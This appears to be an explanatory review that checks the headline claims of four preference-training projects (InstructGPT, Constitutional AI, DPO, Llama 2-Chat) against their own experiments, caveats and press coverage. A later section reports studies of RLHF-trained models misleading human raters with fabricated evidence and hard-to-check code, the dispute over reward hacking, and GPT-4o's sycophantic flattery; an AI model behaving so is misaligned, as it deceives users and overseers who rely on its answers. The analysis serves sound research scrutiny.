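# Headline Claims and Stated Limitations in Four Preference-Training Projects: InstructGPT, Constitutional AI, Direct Preference Optimization and Llama 2-Chat

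## How preference training works and how its claims are checked here

Preference training turns a language model into an assistant. People, or another model, judge which of two or more outputs is better, and training pushes the model towards outputs of the better kind. Four projects made this the standard method between 2022 and 2023. In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In December 2022 Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced people's judgments of harmfulness with AI feedback, meaning labels that a language model produces by applying a short written list of principles, the constitution. In May 2023 *Direct Preference Optimization*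 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO, a simpler method that trains directly on preference pairs. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of downloadable chat models that *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared with closed products such as ChatGPT.

Each project has headline claims, which appear in a title, abstract, announcement or news headline, and caveats, which are the conditions and weaknesses the authors stated about their own result. Several caveats concern a single training step or evaluation choice, so this section first explains how the training and evaluation work.

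### Why a text predictor is a poor assistant

GPT-3 learned only to predict what comes next in text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's launch post for InstructGPT, makes this point with a prompt asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 returned four more requests of the same sort, including one about gravity and one about evolution. This is quite a good prediction, because on a web page such a request could easily belong to a list of exercises and be followed by another exercise. Ouyang and colleagues printed a similar case in French, where a request for a story about a time-travelling frog drew three more story assignments and no story.

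A plain text predictor can often do such tasks, but it is unreliable and needs careful prompting. GPT-3 can do many of them if the prompt opens with a few worked examples (a "few-shot" prompt). OpenAI reasoned that its own training "unlocks" capabilities the model already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

### The three steps of RLHF

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good responses to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step, including some from customers. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward signal, so the model gets no information about which of two acceptable answers is better.

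The second step supplies that signal. Contractors rank several responses to the same prompt, between four and nine of them for InstructGPT, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From the pairs the researchers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives back one number, a prediction of how much raters would like the response. (Anthropic calls it a preference model.) For each pair, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

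$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the logarithm is natural. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ applied to the first response's score minus the second's.

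Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, which produces a larger correction. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

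The helpfulness reward model built by Touvron and colleagues picked the same response as the annotator in 80.7% of pairs where the annotator had called one response significantly better, but in only 54.7% of nearly tied pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. Some of the mismatch arises because people also disagree with each other. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

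In the third step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the scores rise. The early RLHF papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. What the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

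The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model in training, or more exactly the probability it gives to each response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the first step. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the collection $D$ and over the responses that the model in training writes to them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model in training have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the model in training, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the second term, called the KL penalty, penalizes this movement.

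The two earlier responses, with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, can illustrate the trade if we assume they are the only ones possible. The reference model produces each half the time.

| How often the model writes the better response | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective with β = 1 | Objective with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 73% | 1.23 | 0.11 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
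| 100% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.43 |

With β at 1, the 73% mixture scores highest, and a model that always wrote the better response would score lower than one that had not been trained. With β at 0.1, the penalty has little effect. Touvron and colleagues set β even lower, at 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, but a response of several hundred words accumulates far more divergence than this toy case.

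The penalty keeps the model from maximizing the reward freely because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and is accurate only for text like its training data. If training optimizes too hard for the reward model's score, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called overoptimization, and Touvron and colleagues describe its symptom as high scores from the reward model and low ones from human evaluation. The penalty does not eliminate the problem, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes that tuning the penalty can materially change how the final model behaves. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also added a third term to the objective, which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary internet text well, because training on preferences alone had made it worse at some standard tests.

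*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still describes the same recipe, a reward model followed by KL-penalized training, but presents PPO as one of several reinforcement-learning algorithms that can be used.

### How researchers judge the result

The usual measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to that of a named baseline. Ties can make a win rate misleading. The largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it lost 32.5%, slightly fewer than it won.

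A model's win rate depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used 22 models in turn as the baseline, in more than 850,000 comparisons judged by AI models. The choice of baseline affected the resulting rankings about as much as the choice of judge. The strongest model was the worst baseline because it beat every rival on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts could not help rank the rivals against each other.

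Prompts matter as well. When Rafailov and colleagues had a DPO-trained model summarize Reddit posts, the material it had trained on, it won about 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries in the dataset. On news articles it won 36%. (The reference summaries changed along with the articles, so the drop mixes two causes, harder material for the model and perhaps stronger opposition.)

The judge in both of those tests was GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. Rafailov and colleagues checked it against people on a direct comparison of DPO with PPO. People preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time if its instructions mentioned conciseness, and 47% if they asked only which summary better covered the important points, reversing the winner. The team reported all three figures and used the conciseness wording for its main results because it came closer to the human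 verdict. That seems a reasonable choice, but a reader who sees only a win rate wouldn't know it had been made. This problem is not limited to DPO. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared an AI judge's win rates for six chat models with those from human votes, found them biased, and proposed a correction that needs a small sample of human labels.

Human raters also follow instructions. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and Bai and colleagues say this is why two of their older models did not differ more in harmlessness.

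Those harmlessness results are Elo scores. The Elo system comes from chess and turns many pairwise results into one number per player. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 200 means about 76%, whatever the two players' scores. Bai and colleagues remark that only differences between scores are meaningful, so no Elo score marks the point at which a model becomes harmless. Everything said above about prompts and raters also applies to these scores. Another weakness of Elo in its original form is that the scores depend on the order in which the comparisons come in. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, used the Bradley–Terry model instead to get steadier rankings.

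Automatic benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or prompts scored by a program rather than by raters, using a rule such as the share of correct answers. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but their coverage is limited because they favour tasks that are easy to score. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the staples of public benchmarks, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model can therefore improve on benchmarks while raters judge it worse, or the reverse.

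### From the result to the headline

A reader can find a result in half a dozen places. The researchers write the title and abstract mainly for other researchers who are deciding whether to read on. They write the body, which contains the baselines, prompts and rater instructions, for the smaller number who want to check the work or build on it. They write the limitations section for readers too, but also for the reviewers who decide on publication.

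Checking a paper's abstract against its own experiments applies a standard that the field's conferences already set. NeurIPS (2022), the machine-learning conference that accepted the InstructGPT paper, gave authors a checklist under which claims in the abstract and introduction should match the results, including how far one can expect those results to generalize. The conference also encouraged a separate limitations section and promised that reviewers would not penalize honesty in it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions in computational linguistics, asks authors to reflect on the scope of their claims if they tested only a few datasets or languages. NeurIPS (2026) still tells reviewers to reward openness about limitations.

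No such rule applies to a launch post, the developer's own web announcement for customers, journalists and possible recruits. The InstructGPT post carries the names of two researchers, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, and includes thanks to seven members of the communications team and a closing note that the company is hiring. It also has a limitations section, so caveats in a paper don't always disappear from the announcement.

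News stories, written briefly for the general public, come last. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) appeared on the day of the InstructGPT launch and devoted much of its short text to the model's mistakes and biases. It misdescribed the moon landing example, saying that GPT-3 "might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang". In OpenAI's sample, GPT-3 explained nothing and only produced more requests. The error is small, but it makes GPT-3 appear to have gone off topic, when it had actually failed to treat the prompt as an instruction.

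### Four questions and four outcomes

Checking a headline claim means answering four questions. What would an ordinary reader take it to mean? Which experiment bears on it? What condition does the body of the paper add? Does that condition appear in the same sentence as the claim, elsewhere in the abstract, or many pages later in an appendix?

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. The DPO summaries can illustrate them, with invented headlines:

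- "GPT-4 prefers DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries" is supported as stated, at about 61%.
- "DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries" is true only under a condition left out. It holds for Reddit posts with GPT-4 as the judge, and the body of the paper gives both conditions.
- "DPO writes better reports than people do" is broader than what was tested. It might be true, but no experiment in the paper looked at reports.
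- "DPO's summaries of news articles beat the reference summaries" is contradicted by the paper's own results, which put the figure at 36%.

The second and third verdicts are the easiest to confuse. A reader can correct a claim that omits a condition, because the authors state the condition elsewhere, but only a new experiment can settle a claim that goes beyond the tests. Hedges count as part of a claim. Touvron and colleagues write in their abstract that their models "may be a suitable substitute for closed-source models", and the "may" makes this a weaker claim that weaker evidence can support. A title has room for very few conditions, so omitting one there is a lesser fault if the abstract supplies it.

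## The InstructGPT paper: preferred outputs, and smaller gains in truthfulness and toxicity

The title of the InstructGPT paper describes a method and promises no result, but Ouyang and colleagues make four claims in the abstract. They report that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, in tests on OpenAI's own set of prompts. They also report that InstructGPT models were more truthful, produced less toxic text, and had "minimal performance regressions" on public language tests. The evidence is strong for the first claim and weaker for the other three. One of the truthfulness results does not hold for the same 1.3-billion-parameter model that people preferred to GPT-3.

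### How a small model beat a large one

The team kept a test set of 3,196 prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. On such prompts, contractors compared each model's outputs with those of a fixed baseline, a 175B GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning, which the team chose because its quality was near the middle of the models tested. The headline claim rests on the 1.3B InstructGPT having a higher win rate against this baseline than the original 175B GPT-3 did.

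Ouyang and colleagues give no percentage for a direct comparison between those two models. The often-quoted 85 ± 3% preference for InstructGPT (a 95% confidence interval) comes from comparing it with GPT-3 at the same size, 175B. The claim that people preferred a model a hundred times smaller 85% of the time combines two separate results.

Comparing models through a common opponent can exaggerate the gap between them, as one case in the paper shows. The team also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Against the common opponent, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%. When contractors compared the outputs directly, InstructGPT still won, but only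 78% and 79% of the time. So there is no good reason to doubt that the small InstructGPT beat the large GPT-3, but how often it would have won a direct comparison is unknown.

The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers try out models, and over 96% of the data was in English. Most customers had written their prompts for an earlier InstructGPT, so the prompts tended to be phrased as instructions. The team thought this was probably unfair to GPT-3, so it repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

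The abstract includes the words "on our prompt distribution" in the same sentence as the claim, and with those words the claim holds as stated. In the preprint, the team also concludes that spending on alignment (making models do what people intend) is currently more cost-effective than spending on bigger models, but limits this to the kinds of language task that its customers bring. The shorter version that Ouyang and colleagues published at NeurIPS keeps this conclusion but omits the limit.

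### What prompting and imitation had already achieved

GPT-3 without a few-shot prompt was the weakest model in the comparison. A few-shot prompt made it clearly better, supervised fine-tuning improved it again, and RLHF improved it further.

Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate against it at 175B from 85% to 71 ± 4%. The prompt took little effort to find. Two authors each spent an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3, and the team kept the one with the highest reward model score.

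InstructGPT's win rate against the supervised model was the 73.4% given above, so RLHF added a good deal beyond imitation. At 175B, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 60 for RLHF and 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Human preferences account for only part of the improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. Some of it came from the example answers, and a decent prompt could have achieved some of it without any further training.

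### Whose approval it was

The same contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the example answers, ranked outputs for training and did the main evaluation, so the model might have learned the tastes of the people who graded it. To check, the team hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training contractors did. The team also divided the training contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% they achieved for the contractors they were trained on.

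This is good evidence that the model had not overfitted to particular individuals, but much weaker evidence about the public. The second group came from the same two vendors as the first. The five groups had all passed a screening test for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% both on rankings and on flagging sensitive text.

Nineteen contractors answered a survey about themselves. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, ahead of American at 17%.

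The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the team had most comparisons labeled by one contractor each, so it usually couldn't tell whether a preference was nearly unanimous or would have split the group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

### Truthfulness: fewer fabrications, small gains on TruthfulQA

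Two experiments bear on truthfulness, and they differ a lot in how much they found.

The larger effect was on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Contractors found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs on these tasks and in 21% of InstructGPT's. Because closed-domain tasks made up only about 12% of the test prompts, the team pooled results from its three model sizes. The figures therefore do not describe any single size, such as the 1.3B or 175B model.

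The other experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. An answer counts fully only if it is both true and informative, since a model could otherwise score well by declining to answer. The preprint describes the results inconsistently. In the introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", but in the results section, which reports human evaluations, they call the improvements "small but significant".

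The acknowledgements suggest why the paper contains both descriptions. The team thanks Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the three creators of TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the automatic metrics were overstating the gains. Those metrics came from language models trained to grade answers. They showed a large gain at 175B, from 25% true and informative answers for GPT-3 to 69% for InstructGPT. The team evidently switched to human judgments for its main result but left the introduction unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues corrected it in the conference version, where the sentence reads "more often than GPT-3", with no multiple.

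The 1.3B model did not show even this small gain in truthfulness. Human raters judged its TruthfulQA answers slightly worse than those of an ordinary GPT-3 of the same size. The abstract correctly reports that the small model was better liked, but its next sentence, on truthfulness, opens with "Moreover", so a reader will naturally suppose that the small model was more truthful too. The automatic metrics did not show the problem either, since they put the small InstructGPT ahead of its GPT-3 counterpart, by 29% to 19%.

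The exception applies to the 1.3B model trained with an extra term in the objective that rewards it for continuing to predict internet text, and that term is one possible cause. On the automatic metrics, the 1.3B model trained without the term gave true and informative answers 52% of the time. Those metrics are unreliable, so this is only weak evidence, but Ouyang and colleagues warn elsewhere that mixing in internet text could bring back undesirable behavior found in that text.

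### Toxicity: it depended on the request

For toxicity the team used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of them already unpleasant, which the model has to continue. An automatic scorer called the Perspective API then rated the continuations. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when an instruction in front of the sentence asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion. The average scores of the 175B models under different instructions show how much that condition matters (higher is more toxic):

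| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT produces less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asks for respectful output. This advantage disappears without that instruction, and InstructGPT is much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for offensive text. GPT-3's toxicity score hardly changes when it is asked to be respectful because GPT-3 is bad at following instructions, whereas InstructGPT follows both kinds of request well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that InstructGPT follows instructions than that it is less toxic in general. The abstract's claim of "reductions in toxic output generation" is true only when the prompt asks for respectful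 output, a condition that the introduction states but the abstract omits.

RLHF also contributed very little to the reduction, since supervised fine-tuning had already lowered the score under the respectful instruction to 0.199. Human raters, who judged continuations of 1,729 prompts, confirmed the main pattern that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 under the respectful instruction and about as toxic without it. They rated the supervised model the least toxic of all but also liked its continuations least. The team suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate continuations, which are less likely to offend.

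Bias did not improve, and the abstract contains no claim that it did. The team used two sets of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, in which the sentences in each pair differ in a detail such as "he" or "she". They measured bias by taking the entropy of the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. An even split gives 1 bit, the best possible score, while a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.72.

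On Winogender, the 175B GPT-3 and InstructGPT had nearly the same average scores, 0.735 and 0.737. Under the respectful instruction, GPT-3 rose to 0.796 and InstructGPT fell to 0.696, which by this measure makes InstructGPT the more biased model when asked to be respectful. But the measure is crude, because it falls whenever a model becomes more certain, whether or not its choice follows a stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues thought they were seeing greater certainty.

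### How minimal the regressions were

Ouyang and colleagues call the ground that GPT-3 lost on standard tests through preference training an "alignment tax", and they worried about it because a high tax would give developers a reason to skip alignment. The 175B results on four tests show how well their remedy, the internet-text term, worked. DROP asks for reasoning over a paragraph, such as comparing percentages, SQuADv2 asks questions that a passage may or may not answer, and HellaSwag asks which continuation of a scene makes sense. The fourth test is translation from French. (The scores run from 0 to 100 but use different measures, so only comparisons along a row mean anything.)

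| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF without the extra term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
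| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and a good part of the loss in translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The team also tried a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, but raising the penalty to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3B model did not eliminate the losses on DROP and SQuADv2.

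Whether the remaining loss was "minimal" depends on the benchmark and on whether the prompt included worked examples. With examples, the word is fair for DROP and SQuADv2 and a bit generous for translation. Without them, InstructGPT scored 45% lower than GPT-3 on DROP, which no ordinary reader would call minimal. Most of that loss was already there after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. In the body of the paper, the team states that InstructGPT still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation and that more work is needed.

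### What the authors conceded

Ouyang and colleagues were much more careful than most people who later cited them. In their limitations section, they describe the models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" and list toxic and biased outputs, invented facts, and unprompted sexual and violent content. They say that perhaps the greatest limitation is that the models mostly follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm.

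In an example from an appendix to the paper, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responds with more questions of the same type, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggests taking small items from a quiet part of the store, switching bar codes and befriending an employee. InstructGPT is more dangerous here because it follows the instruction, which is also why people preferred it.

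This followed from OpenAI's instructions to the contractors who ranked outputs for training, which put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team "really" cared about. The mismatch probably lowered InstructGPT's scores in the evaluation, which makes its high win rates a little more impressive. It also means the team trained the model towards a somewhat different goal from the one it wanted, which the paper acknowledges.

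The preprint also has a full section titled "Who are we aligning to?". It says the model was shaped by the preferences of the contractors and of the researchers, who wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since their prompts determined what the model was trained on. These customers were an unusual group because most had joined from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees. A customer may also want something that its own users would not, such as a model that keeps people on a site for longer. The paper does not claim that these are the right people to supply preferences, and it says that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

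In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues moved this discussion to an appendix, presumably to save space. A short version remains on the second page, where they explain that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group and not to "human values" in any broader sense. The phrase "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" also stayed in the main text. Someone who reads only the main text still gets the warning, but misses the details about waitlists and customers that make it concrete.

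### Do people prefer answers that are true?

The method depends on raters recognizing a good answer, and one of InstructGPT's faults may have come from the raters. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because contractors had been told to reward humility about uncertain facts. On this explanation, the contractors rewarded answers that sounded humble, the reward model learned to score such answers highly, and the language model learned to hedge even on simple questions.

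In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to persuade raters when it is wrong. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. In the story task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct decisions.

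Approval went up after RLHF and correctness barely moved. On the stories the share of outputs that people accepted rose by 9.4 percentage points with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and by 6.0 with one built for the task. On the programs it rose by 14.3. People also became worse at spotting errors. When the output was wrong, they accepted it this often:

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
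|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model produced more convincing fabricated evidence, in one case a set of economic statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read and passed the few tests a person would think of, even when it failed more of the full set.

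Wen and colleagues' claim that this arises from a standard RLHF pipeline is questionable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the story task had been close to impossible. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text did not contain enough to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models never saw the story, so they could score only how an argument sounded. Because the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly too, training could only teach it to sound right. When the critics reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers.

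Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the three setups, the one that used the stories with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

The critics also cut the text again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, and they report that reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy, was still absent. That fits poorly with their summary, which attributes the entire effect to the missing text. The finding also depends on their definition, which excludes a rising reward with flat accuracy, although that is pretty much what Wen and colleagues were worried about.

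The original team stood by their claim in a reply included in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates human raters who have no time to check a long document. The first point is fair, but few developers would knowingly train on questions that the model cannot answer. The second would be more convincing if the paper had mentioned that the story was withheld.

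The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Wen and colleagues' paper. Their human results are still sound as measurements. Careful, paid people with a few minutes to spare accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that part. The story experiments are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The programming experiment holds up better. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, it had only ten raters, and its reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem rather than from a model of human preferences. Neither side disputes that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

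That incentive has caused trouble in a real product, though the feedback came from users rather than paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

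OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update.

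OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Although the case is more about flattery than factual error, it counts against the idea that a preferred model is an honest one, because a preference test with real users favored the flattering model. Unlike the InstructGPT contractors, users who press a thumbs-up button have no instructions, pay or reason to check anything. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who co-led the InstructGPT team and has since left OpenAI, welcomed the company's account but called any use of thumbs-up data risky: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

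## The InstructGPT launch: press coverage and the models customers received

OpenAI put the InstructGPT paper on its website on 27 January 2022, along with a launch post by two of its authors, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. The post is about as candid as the paper on most points, but it claims too much about the effect of the training on capabilities. More importantly, a footnote discloses that the models customers could use were not the ones the paper had tested.

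### The launch post beside the paper

Lowe and Leike open OpenAI's post by describing the new models as much better than GPT-3 at following users' intentions and also "more truthful and less toxic". Three paragraphs later, they describe the change in toxicity as "small decreases in toxic output generation". This wording is fairer, but the surrounding text omits the condition that the decrease appeared only when the prompt asked for respectful output. They also write that the models make up facts less often, which matches the stronger of the paper's two truthfulness experiments. They report fewer falsehoods on TruthfulQA but don't mention that the smallest model was an exception.

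The post's most striking claim is that contractors preferred the outputs of that smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The post omits the phrase "on our prompt distribution" here, but readers can infer this qualification from its previous paragraph, which explains that the prompts came from customers.

The claim about capabilities is harder to defend. Lowe and Leike write that "we don't have to compromise on GPT‑3's capabilities", as measured by academic language tests. The paper's abstract reports "minimal performance regressions". Further down the post, Lowe and Leike admit to an "alignment tax", which they say their remedy minimizes, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on three of the tests. The paper's results contradict the earlier sentence, and an attentive reader of the post could work out that something was wrong with it.

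OpenAI's tweet that day, which ForkLog reproduced in its story, was less precise than either document. OpenAI called the InstructGPT models "better at following human intent than a 100x larger model" and said that safety and truthfulness had also improved. The tweet omitted the word "small", and the plural "models" suggests that every InstructGPT model was a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, when only one of the three sizes was.

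The post also has a substantial limitations section, in which Lowe and Leike call the models "far from fully aligned or fully safe" and warn that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse. Preventing that would require the model to refuse some instructions, and they describe getting it to do so reliably as an open research problem. They add that training on English instructions biases the model towards the cultural values of English speakers. In a footnote whose absence few readers would have noticed, they report that InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 when OpenAI checked for sexual or violent content, denigration of protected groups and encouragement of abuse. The rates were equally low for both models.

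Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement in bias. OpenAI lists both of the bias tests they used in the post's references but gives no result from either in the body, conceding only that the models still produce biased outputs.

### Which caveats the press kept

The post omitted the finding that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, so an article that mentions it suggests the journalist had gone beyond the post. VentureBeat and Axios both reported the finding, and Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI's answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation* quoted a line from the paper to that effect. ITPro's *OpenAI's new AI model promises to be "more truthful and less toxic"* largely paraphrases the post and omits the finding. So does Kahn's (2022) Fortune newsletter, *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, which drew on interviews with Leike and with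 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

| Outlet | Toxicity fell only slightly | Bias did not improve | Some test scores fell | Easier to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| VentureBeat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tech Brew | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ITPro | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fortune (Kahn) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

This coverage was better than the usual complaints about technology journalism would suggest. Every outlet in the table also reported that the model still made mistakes or produced harmful text. None mentioned the condition about respectful prompts, which a journalist could have found only in the paper.

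ITPro's headline repeats the opening phrase of OpenAI's post, but the article itself includes the phrase "small decreases" and covers most of the limitations section, including the point that the average contractor's preference may be the wrong target for text that affects a minority. PC Gamer used the same opening phrase in its headline, *Human reinforced learning could mean 'more truthful and less toxic' AI*, so people who saw only these headlines got the strongest version of OpenAI's claim.

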